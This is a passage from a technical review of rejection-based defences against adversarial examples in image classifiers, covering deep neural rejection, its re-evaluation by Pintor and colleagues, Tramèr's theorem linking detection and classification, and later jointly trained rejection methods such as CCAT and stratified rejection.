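An attack that stopped as soon as class 2 overtook class 1 would end at the partway stage, with an image that the classifier rejects. The attack continues past this stage because its objective leaves out class 0, which represents rejection. If the objective included class 0 as another wrong class, class 0 would be the best competitor at the partway stage, with its fixed score of 0.5. The attacker could then improve the objective only by lowering *s*₁, and nothing would push *s*₂ above the threshold.

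The objective still does not require a successful attack's score to exceed *θ*. An image with scores of 0.05 and 0.45 for the first two classes has an Ω of −0.40, and one with scores of 0.30 and 0.55 has an Ω of −0.25. The attack minimises Ω, so it ranks the first image above the second, even though the classifier rejects the first and accepts the second as class 2. The test of neural rejection on the iCub images had the same weakness.

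### Flat regions

An RBF SVM's score is almost flat far from the support vectors, which makes the SVM useful for rejection but also hard to attack with gradients. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by an overlapping group, reported that attacks on DNR often got stuck inside the rejection region for this reason.

The slope depends strongly on *γ*. At a distance of 3 from a support vector with a weight of 1, the slope is 2 × *γ* × 3 × exp(−9*γ*). This is 0.0007 for *γ* = 1 and 0.24 for *γ* = 0.1, about 330 times as large. Crecchi and colleagues therefore used a technique they call gamma smoothing, which computes the gradient on a substitute DNR with a smaller *γ* to give the attacker a larger slope to follow.

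On CIFAR-10, the combiner's settings made the slopes even smaller. The cap *C* on each support vector's weight was 0.0001, and each class had its own SVM and about 1,000 training images, so all the images of a class together could raise its score by at most 0.1.

Both groups also varied the step size. At each iteration, the attack starts with a small step, doubles it repeatedly, and keeps the step that gives the lowest value of Ω. A large step can move the image across a flat region where small steps would stall.

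### The original experiments

Sotgiu and colleagues compared DNR with neural rejection, which uses only the last layer, and with the undefended network. They trained the networks on 30,000 MNIST images and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. They averaged results over five runs, each using 10,000 other images to train the SVMs and 1,000 to test. They limited the L2 norm of the attacker's perturbations, raising the limit in stages, and set *θ* so that both defences rejected 10% of clean images.

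The undefended network was slightly more accurate on clean images, because the two defences rejected some of them. Under attack, both defences did better than the undefended network, and DNR did slightly better than neural rejection. At small budgets, the altered images were far from the training data, and the rejection rate rose with the budget. At larger budgets, their representations were among those of other classes, and neither defence could detect them.

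The extra layers did not always help DNR detect more attacks, which was their purpose. For CIFAR-10 budgets between 0.1 and 1, and for an MNIST budget of 0.5, neural rejection rejected more altered images than DNR did. DNR was still more accurate at these budgets because it assigned more of the accepted images to their original class.

The scoring also makes the accuracy curves harder to read at small budgets, because a rejection counted as an error on a clean image but as a success on an altered one. Suppose a classifier gets 880 of 1,000 clean images right, gets 20 wrong and rejects 100, for an accuracy of 88%. An attack too weak to change any of these decisions would raise the accuracy to 98%, because the 100 rejections would count as successes. An increase in accuracy at the smallest budgets is therefore not enough to show that the defence is catching attacks.

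At very large budgets, accuracy should fall to zero, since an attacker with no limit could replace the image with one from another class. Sotgiu and colleagues use this to check their attack. If accuracy stays above zero, the attack has probably failed to find adversarial examples that exist. They report that their attack broke DNR at larger budgets, but an attack can succeed at those budgets and still miss many adversarial examples at smaller ones.

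### The same defence under two attacks

Sotgiu's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2023), gave exact figures for DNR at one budget per dataset. It used a different MNIST network from the 2019 paper and added ImageNet10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, for which it used AlexNet. It compared the attack that varies its step size with ordinary PGD, which uses a fixed step size. The table gives robust accuracy, counting rejections as successes.

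| Dataset and L2 budget | Attack | Undefended | Neural rejection | DNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.5 | Variable step | 20% | 60% | 71% |
| MNIST, 1.5 | Fixed step | 25% | 82% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.2 | Variable step | 42% | 46% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.2 | Fixed step | 38% | 43% | 95% |
| ImageNet10, 1.0 | Variable step | 23% | 41% | 55% |
| ImageNet10, 1.0 | Fixed step | 24% | 43% | 58% |

DNR was nearly perfect against the fixed-step attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but its accuracy was 29 and 42 percentage points lower, respectively, against the variable-step attack. Sotgiu warns that the fixed-step results give a false sense of security. The variable-step attack is not always stronger, though. On CIFAR-10 it did less damage than the fixed-step attack to both the undefended network and neural rejection, so a careful evaluator would run both attacks and count an image as safe only if neither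 attack succeeded on it.

DNR did better than neural rejection by 10 to 14 percentage points when the lower figure for each classifier is used. DNR's figures are only upper limits on its robust accuracy. Two years before the thesis, *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) had reduced DNR's robust accuracy from 75% to 3% in its own test.

The CIFAR-10 budget was also very small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an L2 change of 0.2 spread evenly over them shifts each by 0.0036, less than one of the 255 steps in an image file. The usual budget on this dataset is now an L∞ limit of 8/255, which allows an L2 change of up to 1.74, almost nine times as large. On MNIST, an L2 budget of 1.5 spread evenly shifts each pixel by about 14 steps.

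Some of the gain comes from allowing the defences to reject 10% of clean images. If the undefended CIFAR-10 network rejected a random 10% of all images, its accuracy under the fixed-step attack would rise from 38% to 44% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38). Neural rejection reached 43% under the same attack, so at this budget it did no better than random rejection. DNR's lowest figure, 53%, was nine points above this baseline. On MNIST and ImageNet10, both defences were well above the random-rejection baselines of 28% and 31% respectively.

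### Choosing the threshold

A higher *θ* catches more altered images but also rejects more clean ones. In the three-class example, raising *θ* from 0.5 to 0.6 would reject the final attack image, whose top score is 0.58, and still accept the original, whose top score is 0.62. It would also reject any clean image with a top score of 0.55. If *θ* were lowered to 0.3, the defence would accept even the partway image, as class 2.

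Sotgiu and colleagues plotted accuracy under attack against the false rejection rate for several budgets, so that a designer can choose a rate other than the 10% they used. The right rate depends on the application. A photo-tagging service might annoy its users by rejecting one picture in ten, but an entry system could send rejected cases to a guard on duty.

The combiner's scores are not probabilities, so a value such as 0.5 has no fixed meaning and a designer has to set *θ* from data. The SecML tutorial sets it so that the classifier rejects 10% of 1,000 test images, then takes an image to attack from the same set. This guarantees the rate only for those images. With a sample of that size, the rate on new images could easily be anywhere from 8% to 12% by chance. Testing the threshold on a separate set of clean images would show how close the rate stays to 10%.

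Setting a threshold on clean images also does not show how far an attacker can raise the score of a wrong class. Two classifiers with the same false rejection rate may differ greatly in how much an attacker must change an image before they accept the wrong answer, so a designer still has to measure accuracy under attack at each threshold.

### FADER: fewer points to compare

DNR takes less compute to train than methods that generate adversarial examples, but it is slow to use because each SVM computes every new image's similarity to each of its support vectors. The number of support vectors tends to grow with the training set, and the CIFAR-10 combiner kept all 10,000 of its training images as support vectors.

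FADER, short for "fast adversarial example rejection", replaces each SVM with a small RBF network. For each class, the network's score has the form

*f*(**z**) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ exp(−*γ*ᵢ‖**z** − **r**ᵢ‖²) + *b*

where **z** is the representation of the new image and the **r**ᵢ are reference points, called prototypes. The formula is nearly the same as an SVM's, but the designer fixes the number of prototypes in advance. Training can place them anywhere, whereas support vectors have to be training images, and each prototype has its own width *γ*ᵢ. A few well-placed prototypes can therefore cover a region that an SVM would cover with hundreds of support vectors. Crecchi and colleagues replaced the 736 support vectors of neural rejection on MNIST with ten prototypes, and its clean accuracy hardly changed, from 98.4% to 98.5%.

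DNR's clean accuracy rose from 96.1% to 98.9% on MNIST and fell from 91.3% to 89.2% on CIFAR-10. If rejections counted as errors, a classifier that rejects 10% of clean images could score at most 90%, so at least some of these figures must exclude rejections from the errors. They are therefore not comparable with the clean accuracies in the original DNR experiments.

Sotgiu measured how long both versions took to classify 5,000 images. The totals in the table are sums of the published support-vector and prototype counts for each layer and the combiner, because some of the printed totals leave components out.

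| Dataset | Support vectors in DNR | Prototypes in FADER | Network alone | DNR | DNR with FADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14,567 | 560 | 0.6 s | 5.3 s | 2.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 25,555 | 1,000 | 1.2 s | 16.9 s | 4.9 s |
| ImageNet10 | 18,957 | 550 | 15.5 s | 73.3 s | 50.1 s |

FADER cut the number of stored points by a factor of more than 25 but made DNR only 1.5 to 3.5 times as fast. It reduced memory use by more than that, cutting the storage for these points on CIFAR-10 from 311 MB to 22 MB, which matters for small devices. The comparison with the network alone exaggerates how much time rejection adds, because the network ran on a GPU and the detectors on a CPU.

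Crecchi and colleagues describe FADER's robustness as comparable to the original defences'. The figures in Sotgiu's thesis support this for ImageNet10, where the lower of the two attack results was 55% both with and without FADER. But with FADER, robust accuracy fell from 71% to 62% on MNIST and from 53% to 40% on CIFAR-10. The 40% on CIFAR-10 is two points above the undefended network and below the 44% for random refusal.

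FADER may not cause all of this loss. Under the fixed-step attack on CIFAR-10, DNR scored 95% and the FADER version 40%, but the variable-step attack reduced DNR to 53%. RBF networks with fewer and wider prototypes may give the attacker more useful gradients. If so, the attack measures FADER's weakness more accurately than DNR's, and some of DNR's apparent advantage comes from adversarial examples that the attack failed to find.

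Crecchi and colleagues also tested an attacker who did not know about the detector. On MNIST, the accuracy of DNR and both versions of neural rejection rose again at the largest budgets. Because the attack did not take rejection into account, it moved the images so far from the training data that the detectors rejected them.

### Poisoning DNR

The layer SVMs, the combiner and the threshold all depend on data, so an attacker who can add to that data might be able to make DNR accept images it should reject. Sotgiu and colleagues left poisoning to future work in 2019, as did Sotgiu in 2023, and a limited literature search found no later test of poisoning against DNR.

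The threshold *θ* is the simplest target. Suppose a defender sets it to reject the lowest-scoring 10% of 1,000 clean images, and an attacker adds 50 images that score below all of them. The defender now rejects 105 of the 1,050 images, only 55 of them genuine. The threshold falls from about the 100th-lowest genuine score to about the 55th-lowest, so more adversarial examples would pass.

The combiner may have a more serious weakness. For an image unlike anything in the training set, every layer SVM outputs roughly the constant *b* for every class, so very different unfamiliar images produce nearly the same 30 scores. An attacker could plant scattered, unfamiliar images, all labelled 7, to train the combiner to classify this pattern as 7. On MNIST, each combiner weight was capped at 0.1. If the combiner's constant for the digit 7 were −1 and the threshold 0.5, the attacker would need at least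 16 planted images at the maximum weight, out of 10,000, to push this pattern's score above the threshold. DNR might then accept many other unfamiliar images as 7s.

This calculation assumes that the planted images produce almost identical scores and that no clean images with the same pattern counteract them. The attacker would also need to control the labels. A filter that discards outliers from the training data could remove the planted images, since the attack works only if they are unlike the rest of the training set.

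## 2021 to 2022: deep neural rejection broken, and a theorem on detection

The robust accuracy reported for deep neural rejection (DNR) depends on how well the attacker searched for adversarial examples. In a 2022 revision of *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor and colleagues attacked DNR again and, by repairing the attack, reduced its robust accuracy from 75% to 3%. Four of the eight researchers (Angelo Sotgiu, Ambra Demontis, Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli) had also designed DNR. According to the paper, nobody had previously shown a fault in DNR's evaluation.

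### Signs that an attack has failed

When an attack finds no adversarial example, the classifier may be robust, or the attack may have searched badly. To tell the two apart, Pintor and colleagues look for six warning signs in the attack's own progress:

- The gradient is zero or impossible to compute, so the attacker has no direction to follow.
- The loss is erratic. At 100 random points very close to the image, it differs from the loss at the image by more than 10% on average.
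- The search found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later image that fails.
- The loss was still improving by more than 1% over the last ten steps.
- The attack fooled a substitute model but not the real one.
- The attack fails even with no limit on how much it may change the image.

The third problem came from a common programming error. Four widely used attack libraries, CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks, had versions of projected gradient descent (PGD) that returned only the last image of the search. Defences tested with these versions may have looked more robust than they were.

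The last sign is the most general. The designers of DNR had used a similar check in 2019, because no classifier can withstand an attacker with no limits.

A warning sign means that a test is unreliable, but it doesn't prove that the defence is weak. None of the signs appeared for one adversarially trained classifier with a robust accuracy of 48%. For five other published robust classifiers, the unlimited attack failed on two to five of the ten images tried, so their true robust accuracy could be lower than reported.

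### The re-test

Pintor and colleagues attacked DNR on 100 test images, with a budget of 0.031, a step size of 0.3 and 50 steps. The budget is about 8/255, the value they used for all their CIFAR models. Their appendix does not give the norm for DNR, but it was almost certainly L∞. They liken the attack to one they ran under L∞, and an L2 budget of 0.031 would be smaller than any in the 2019 experiments.

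They first ran what they describe as the original attack, a form of PGD that does not normalise the gradient. Ordinary PGD with an L∞ budget uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so it moves every pixel by the full step. Without normalisation, each pixel moves in proportion to its gradient, and an RBF SVM's gradients are tiny far from the training data. If the gradient at a pixel is 0.001, a step size of 0.3 moves that pixel by 0.0003, and 50 such steps move it by 0.015, less than half the budget.

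Two of the warning signs appeared. On all 100 images, the loss was still improving when the attack stopped. Even with no limit on changes, the attack failed on all ten images that Pintor and colleagues tried. They found that the search sometimes got trapped in the rejection region.

They then ran the attack for more steps and changed its objective to keep the adversarial images out of the rejection region. Robust accuracy fell from 75% to 3%, a drop far too large to be due to chance. They made both changes together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The 3% is three images out of 100, and with a sample that small the true figure could be as high as about 8%.

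### Why the 75% does not match the 2019 curves

The attack that gave 75% was probably weaker than the one in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*. The 2019 attack varied its step size, and its published objective already left out the rejection class, which is much the same fix the re-test made. The 2019 experiments also used the L2 norm and averaged five runs of 1,000 images each. The 75% is therefore the re-test's starting point, and DNR's designers did not claim it in 2019.

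On CIFAR-10, an L∞ change of 0.031 is an L2 change of at most 1.72, so every image that fooled DNR in the re-test was within that L2 distance of its original. The re-tested DNR model's robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.72 can therefore be no more than 3% on the images tested. That budget is close to the largest CIFAR-10 budget of 2019, 2. The re-test shows that DNR gives almost no protection at the budget researchers now commonly use, but it doesn't show how DNR performs at much smaller ones, such as the L2 budget of 0.2 at which Sotgiu reported 53%.

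Normalising the gradient does not fully solve the problem either. The fixed-step attack in Sotgiu's thesis normalised its steps, but DNR still looked much more robust against it than against the variable-step attack.

### How an automatic attack went wrong

Pintor and colleagues also tried two versions of AutoPGD, which adjusts its step size by itself and forms part of the standard AutoAttack collection. The version that maximises the usual loss, cross-entropy, reduced DNR to 2%. The other reduced it only to 20%. It maximises the difference of logits ratio (DLR), defined as

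DLR = (*s*₍best other₎ − *s*₍true₎) / (*s*₍highest₎ − *s*₍third₎)

The numerator is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score. Dividing by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores makes the ratio independent of scale, so a defence cannot disrupt the attack by multiplying all its scores by a constant.

That division causes problems with RBF SVMs. Far from the training data, the scores for all classes are nearly equal, so the denominator becomes extremely small. Dividing even a tiny lead by it can then give a large value that looks like a great success. The table shows an invented example with three classes and a rejection threshold of 0.5.

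| Altered image | True class | Wrong class | Other wrong class | DLR | Cross-entropy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from all data | −1.0000 | −0.9998 | −0.9999 | 1.00 | 1.10 | Reject |
| Near a wrong class | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 1.42 | Wrong class |

Of the two images, an attack that maximises DLR selects the one that the classifier rejects. The other image has the higher cross-entropy, because cross-entropy depends on the size of the differences between scores.

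DNR was one of seven defences that Pintor and colleagues re-tested because they knew or suspected that the original evaluations were flawed. The next table gives robust accuracy for six of them. It omits the seventh, which is based on JPEG compression, because AutoPGD could not compute gradients through it.

| Defence | Original attack | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
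| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| *k*-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector by Yu and colleagues | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| DNR | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The two automatic attacks, cross-entropy and DLR, have different weaknesses. Cross-entropy failed against defensive distillation, which pushes the network's output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient vanishes. DLR avoids this problem because it uses the scores before they are converted to probabilities. But it did badly because it could not get past the rejection in the detector by Yu and colleagues, which measures how much the network's decision changes around an image.

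Running both attacks and keeping the lower result would have exposed four of the six defences almost completely. The *k*-winners-take-all network and the random transformations make the gradient erratic, so the attacker has to average it over many nearby points. The repaired attack on *k*-winners-take-all used 2,000 points, but some of its warning signs remained, so the 9% may still be too high.

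### Fooling a classifier and a detector together

When the detector is separate from the classifier, the attacker has to fool both. Many attacks minimise the sum *f* + *λg*, where *f* is low when the classifier is wrong and *g* is low when the detector accepts the image. The sum can keep falling because one term improves while the other stays too high for the attack to succeed, and there may be no single *λ* that suits every image.

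Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, avoid the sum. At each step, the attacker improves either *f* or *g*, first removing the part of the step that would affect the other. Suppose the best direction for fooling the classifier is (2, 1) and the best direction for passing the detector is (−1, 0). A step along (2, 1) would undo progress against the detector. Removing the conflicting part leaves (0, 1), which still helps against the classifier and, to a first approximation, leaves the detector's output unchanged.

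Bryniarski and colleagues used this attack on four leading detection defences, none of which was DNR. It reduced the accuracy of all four to zero, and none detected any of the altered images.

### From a detector to a classifier

Each of these attacks had to be run against a particular defence. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, first released in 2021, Tramèr (2022) asked what would follow if a detector's claimed robustness were true. He proved that any robust detector can be converted into a robust classifier. The detector can reject an input instead of assigning it a class, but the resulting classifier must always assign one.

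Take an image **x** of class *y*, and let *d* measure the distance between two images. A classifier is robust on **x** at distance *ε* if it answers *y* for every image within *ε* of **x**, including **x** itself. A detector is robust on **x** at distance *ε* if

- it answers *y* for the unaltered image **x**, and
- it either answers *y* or rejects for every other image within *ε* of **x**.

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. It is also stricter than the scoring in the DNR experiments, which counted the rejection of an altered image as a success even when DNR also rejected the original.

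The theorem states that if a detector is robust on some share of images at distance *ε*, one can build a classifier that is robust on at least that share at distance *ε*/2. The classifier treats an input **x′** as follows:

1. Run the detector on **x′**. If it gives a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects **x′**, search all the images within *ε*/2 of **x′** for one that the detector accepts. Return the class it gives that image.
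3. If there is no such image, return a class at random.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on **x** at distance *ε* and the attacker has moved **x** to **x′**, at most *ε*/2 away. If the detector accepts **x′**, it must output *y*, because **x′** is within *ε* of **x**.

If the detector rejects **x′**, the search is certain to find something, because **x** itself is within *ε*/2 of **x′** and the detector accepts **x**. The search might return a different image **z**, but the triangle inequality limits how far away **z** can be. This rule says that a direct route is never longer than a detour:

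*d*(**x**, **z**) ≤ *d*(**x**, **x′**) + *d*(**x′**, **z**) ≤ *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε*

So **z** is within *ε* of **x**, and since the detector accepts **z**, it must label it *y*. The classifier therefore returns *y* in every case. It also loses no accuracy on clean images, because it outputs the detector's label whenever the detector accepts the input.

A one-dimensional example shows why the distance is halved. Suppose the original input is 0, its class is A and *ε* is 1. The detector answers A up to 0.2, rejects inputs between 0.2 and 1.1, and answers B above 1.1. If the attacker moves the input to 0.5, the detector rejects it, and the search covers the range from 0 to 1, where every accepted input has class A. If the attacker could move the input to 0.7, the search would reach 1.2 and might return B.

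Therefore, if no classifier with a given clean accuracy can exceed some robust accuracy at distance *ε*, no detector with that clean accuracy can exceed that robust accuracy at distance 2*ε*. Tramèr applies this result to certain artificial tasks where clean and robust accuracy are known to conflict, although the paper prints *ε*/2 where the theorem gives 2*ε*.

### From a classifier to a detector

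The conversion also works in the other direction. Given a classifier that is robust at distance *ε*/2, a detector can run it on the input and then search all images within *ε*/2 for one that the classifier labels differently. The detector rejects the input if it finds one, and otherwise returns the classifier's answer.

Suppose the classifier is robust on **x**, so it assigns every image within *ε*/2 of **x** to class *y*. The detector then finds no disagreement around **x** and answers correctly. If an attacker moves **x** by up to *ε*, to **x′**, the point halfway between them is within *ε*/2 of both, so the classifier assigns that point to *y*. If the classifier assigns **x′** to any other class, the detector's search around **x′** will include the halfway point, find the disagreement and reject **x′**.

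Tramèr states this result for any measure of distance, but the argument needs a point halfway between two inputs. Such a point always exists under the L2 and L∞ norms if pixels can take any value between 0 and 1. It may not exist under some other measures. For example, if distance is the number of changed words in an email, no email is halfway between two that differ by one word.

A serious drawback of the detector built this way is that it rejects any clean image with a differently classified neighbour within *ε*/2, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy at *ε*/2. On CIFAR-10, a classifier by Rebuffi and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 59% at 10/255 and 44% at 13/255. Its robust accuracy at 20/255 could be no higher than 44%, whereas a detector built from it would have a robust accuracy of about 59% at that distance but would fail to classify about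 41% of clean images.

### The parallel with error-correcting codes

A similar factor of two appears in error-correcting codes, which protect messages sent over unreliable lines. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver can detect the damage, because neither 000 nor 111 arrives. The receiver can correct only one flipped digit, by choosing the nearer valid message. With two flips, 000 might arrive as 110, which is closer to 111.

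Tramèr compares a clean image to a valid message and an adversarial example to a damaged one. A code that detects two errors keeps its valid messages far enough apart to correct one. Similarly, a detector that is robust at *ε* has to keep the region it accepts as one class away from clean images of other classes, which leaves room to correct changes of up to *ε*/2.

### Fourteen published detectors

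The constructed classifier cannot be used in practice because it has to search the images near its input for one that is accepted. With a budget of 4/255, each colour value in an ordinary image file can take up to nine settings, so a CIFAR-10 image has up to 9³⁰⁷² neighbours, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Gradient methods search faster but are not guaranteed to find an accepted image.

Tramèr instead uses the theorem to judge whether a detector's reported results are plausible. He compares two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10, a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 and a detector with 90% at 8/255. By the theorem, the detector could be turned into a classifier as good as the first, ignoring running time. Experts would doubt the first defence at once, because the best known classifier reached only about 79% at 4/255, but they might believe the second because many researchers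 thought detection was easier.

He applied this test to 14 published detectors. Many of the papers did not report robust accuracy in his sense, so he calculated a lower limit:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − false rejection rate − share of attacks missed − error on clean images

For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported a false rejection rate of up to 20%, a miss rate of up to 19% and a clean error of 5% on CIFAR-10, at an L2 budget of 4. By these figures, their detector should have a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached a robust accuracy of 10% at a budget of 2.

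The table also gives results for detectors by Miller, Feinman, Yu, Roth and Jha, each with colleagues. Two of the researchers who developed the Miller detector also wrote the 2019 survey in which they doubted whether attackers would know a detector's details.

| Detector | Dataset | Detector's budget | Implied robust accuracy | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
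| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Yu | ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

All but two of the 14 detectors, Roth's and Jha's, implied a classifier better than any known. Tramèr describes the 12 implied classifiers as far better than the best existing ones. That fits most of them, but the margin was only seven percentage points for Feinman's detector and two for Yu's. These figures are lower limits, so the papers' actual claims may have been stronger.

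Raghuram and colleagues also tested their detector on MNIST, with an L2 budget of 8.9. That is more than the average distance between an MNIST image and the nearest image of another digit. An attacker with this budget could often replace the image with one of a different digit, yet the reported results imply a robust accuracy of at least 74%. Their adaptive attack must therefore have missed many adversarial examples.

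Most of the other papers had not tested adaptive attacks. They measured how well a detector caught a fixed set of existing attacks, and Tramèr treats these results as estimates of the worst case. The theorem applies only to claims that a detector handles every possible change within the budget, so it does not cover a claim to catch only those existing attacks, or only attackers who know little about the detector.

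### What the comparison can miss

A detector that fails the check may still work, because its designers might have made a breakthrough, and only a successful attack can show that they have not. Tramèr considers a breakthrough unlikely, partly because many of the detectors rely on simple statistical tests, and simple methods have generally failed to make classifiers robust. His argument also assumes that unlimited computing time would not help to build a more robust classifier. If it would, a fast detector could be much more robust than any fast classifier without contradicting the theorem.

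There is some evidence that computing time is not the main obstacle. Adversarially trained classifiers can already label every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack, but they do much worse on new images, which suggests a shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that on one artificial task a robust classifier needs more training data than an ordinary one, however much computing power is available. Tramèr's construction needs no extra data, because it only adds a search to a trained detector at the time of use. However, researchers have devised artificial tasks on which robust classification is possible but takes an impractical amount of computing. Tramèr calls these tasks unnatural and acknowledges that the question is open for real images.

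A weak detector can also pass the check. If the 75% in the DNR re-test had been correct, it would have implied a classifier with a robust accuracy of at most 75% at 4/255. Researchers had already achieved 79%, so the check would not have flagged the claim, although the true figure was 3% or less. An expert might still have been suspicious, because the 79% came from adversarial training and DNR uses an ordinary network, but how a detector was made is not part of the check.

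The theorem also does not cover attacks that place a visible patch, such as a printed sticker, anywhere in the picture. Such a change is usually measured by the size of the patch, which does not obey the triangle inequality. If one patch covers the top left corner and another of the same size covers the bottom right, a single patch covering both would have to cover almost the whole image, not just twice the area of one patch. An image that the classifier finds during its search could therefore lie outside the range in which the detector is reliable, so the proof fails.

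### Certified detectors

Some defences come with a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a given image. The share of test images with such a proof is the defence's certified robust accuracy. A stronger attack cannot lower this figure, as it can the accuracies in the detector papers.

Tramèr compared a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues with a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues, both on CIFAR-10 with L∞ budgets. The detector had a certified robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and the classifier had 39% at 4/255. At double those budgets, the figures were 32% and 33%. In both cases the detector did about as well as the classifier with half the budget, as the theorem would suggest.

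The theorem did not require the figures to match so closely. A much better detector would have implied only that a slow classifier could reach a much higher certified accuracy. That would not be surprising, because anyone with unlimited time could certify a robust classifier by checking every image within the budget. The match rests on only two comparisons, but it fits Tramèr's view that, with current methods, a reject option roughly doubles the budget a defence can withstand.

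## 2020 to 2026: networks trained to reject, and newer detectors

Neural rejection and deep neural rejection (DNR) add a rejector to a finished network, so they depend on representations that an attacker can push into the wrong class. NULL labelling instead trained one network to both classify and reject, but its designers tested it only against weak attackers. From 2019, several groups returned to joint training and included stronger attacks in it. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) review this work in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* and criticise it for not penalising the rejection of altered images.

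### Less confidence for larger changes

Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give the correct class everywhere within the budget. In 2020 Stutz and colleagues proposed confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which teaches it to be less certain the more an image has changed. For a change **δ** and *K* classes, the training target is a mixture of two sets of probabilities:

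*λ* × (1 for the true class) + (1 − *λ*) × (1/*K* for every class), where *λ* = (1 − ‖**δ**‖ / *ε*)ᵖ

The exponent *p* sets how quickly the certainty falls. During training, an attack searches for the change within the budget that gives a wrong class the highest probability. Training then minimises the cross-entropy between the network's output and the target for that change. The network also trains on clean images with their ordinary labels. In use, the classifier rejects any image whose highest probability is below a threshold *θ*.

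Training a network to reject inputs is meant to stop attacks that were not used in training. A network trained to give low confidence at the edge of the perturbation budget may also give low confidence for larger perturbations, or for those measured under a different norm.

Chen and colleagues tested CCAT on MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.4. It rejected 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy of 75.5%. But for 99.3% of the test images, they found a change of at most 0.02 that made the classifier reject the image. That is a twentieth of the budget, or about 5 of the 255 brightness steps.

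The training target helps explain this. With *p* = 10, *ε* = 0.4 and ten classes, the target for the true class is 0.64 after a change of 0.02 (*λ* = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), but only 0.15 after a change of 0.1. A network that followed these targets would reject slightly altered digits at any strict threshold, even though an ordinary adversarially trained network could classify many of them.

Pintor and colleagues' warning signs indicated that a robust accuracy of 90% for a network by Stutz and colleagues was unreliable. It is unclear whether this was a CCAT network, but CCAT could well cause such a problem, because gradients are small where a network gives every class nearly the same probability. An attack can stall there, as it did in the flat regions of DNR.

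### Estimating the probability of the true class

Pang and colleagues (2022) combined the usual measure of confidence, the probability *p*ₘₐₓ that the network gives its chosen class, with what they call true confidence, the probability it gives the true class.

Suppose *p*ₘₐₓ is above one half. If the chosen class is right, the true confidence equals *p*ₘₐₓ, so it is also above one half. If the chosen class is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most 1 − *p*ₘₐₓ, which is below one half. A rule that rejects every image with either measure below one half would therefore never accept an error, however confident the classifier was.

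A classifier in use cannot apply this rule, because the true class is unknown. Pang and colleagues therefore train an extra output of the network to estimate the true confidence, adding a penalty for poor estimates to the usual adversarial training loss. The classifier then applies the rule using this estimate, which they call rectified confidence.

A rough estimate is enough when the network is confident. At a *p*ₘₐₓ of 0.9, the true confidence is either 0.9 or at most 0.1, so an error of up to 0.4 does no harm. At a *p*ₘₐₓ of 0.55, the estimate can be off by only 0.05. The proof covers the true confidence but not the estimate, and an attacker can look for images that make both the class and the estimate wrong.

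### Charging for rejections

Chen and colleagues count it as a failure if a self-driving car's classifier rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign that it could have read, since a person may have to step in.

They therefore assign each rejection a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the size *r* of the change. Rejecting a clean image costs 1, as much as an error, and the loss never rises as *r* grows. They call this stratified rejection. A step loss charges 1 for changes up to a fraction *α*₀ of the budget and nothing beyond it. A ramp loss falls gradually:

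(1 − *r*/*ε*)ᵗ

The table shows three such losses for a budget of 0.4.

| Size of change | Step, *α*₀ = 0.25 | Ramp, *t* = 1 | Ramp, *t* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For each test image, the attacker picks the altered version that gives the defender the highest loss. An accepted error has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss that depends on the size of the alteration. The total robust loss is the average of these highest losses over all test images.

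A designer may not know which loss suits the eventual application, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve. For each *α* between 0 and 1, let *s*(*α*) be the share of images for which the attacker can cause either

- an error or a rejection with a change of at most *αε*, or
- an accepted error with a change of at most *ε*.

At *α* = 0 the only rejections that count against the defence are those of clean images, and at *α* = 1 all rejections count. The curve is enough to calculate the total robust loss for any rejection loss that never rises with *r*. The total robust loss is *s*(*α*₀) for the step loss, and the average height of the curve for the ramp loss with *t* = 1.

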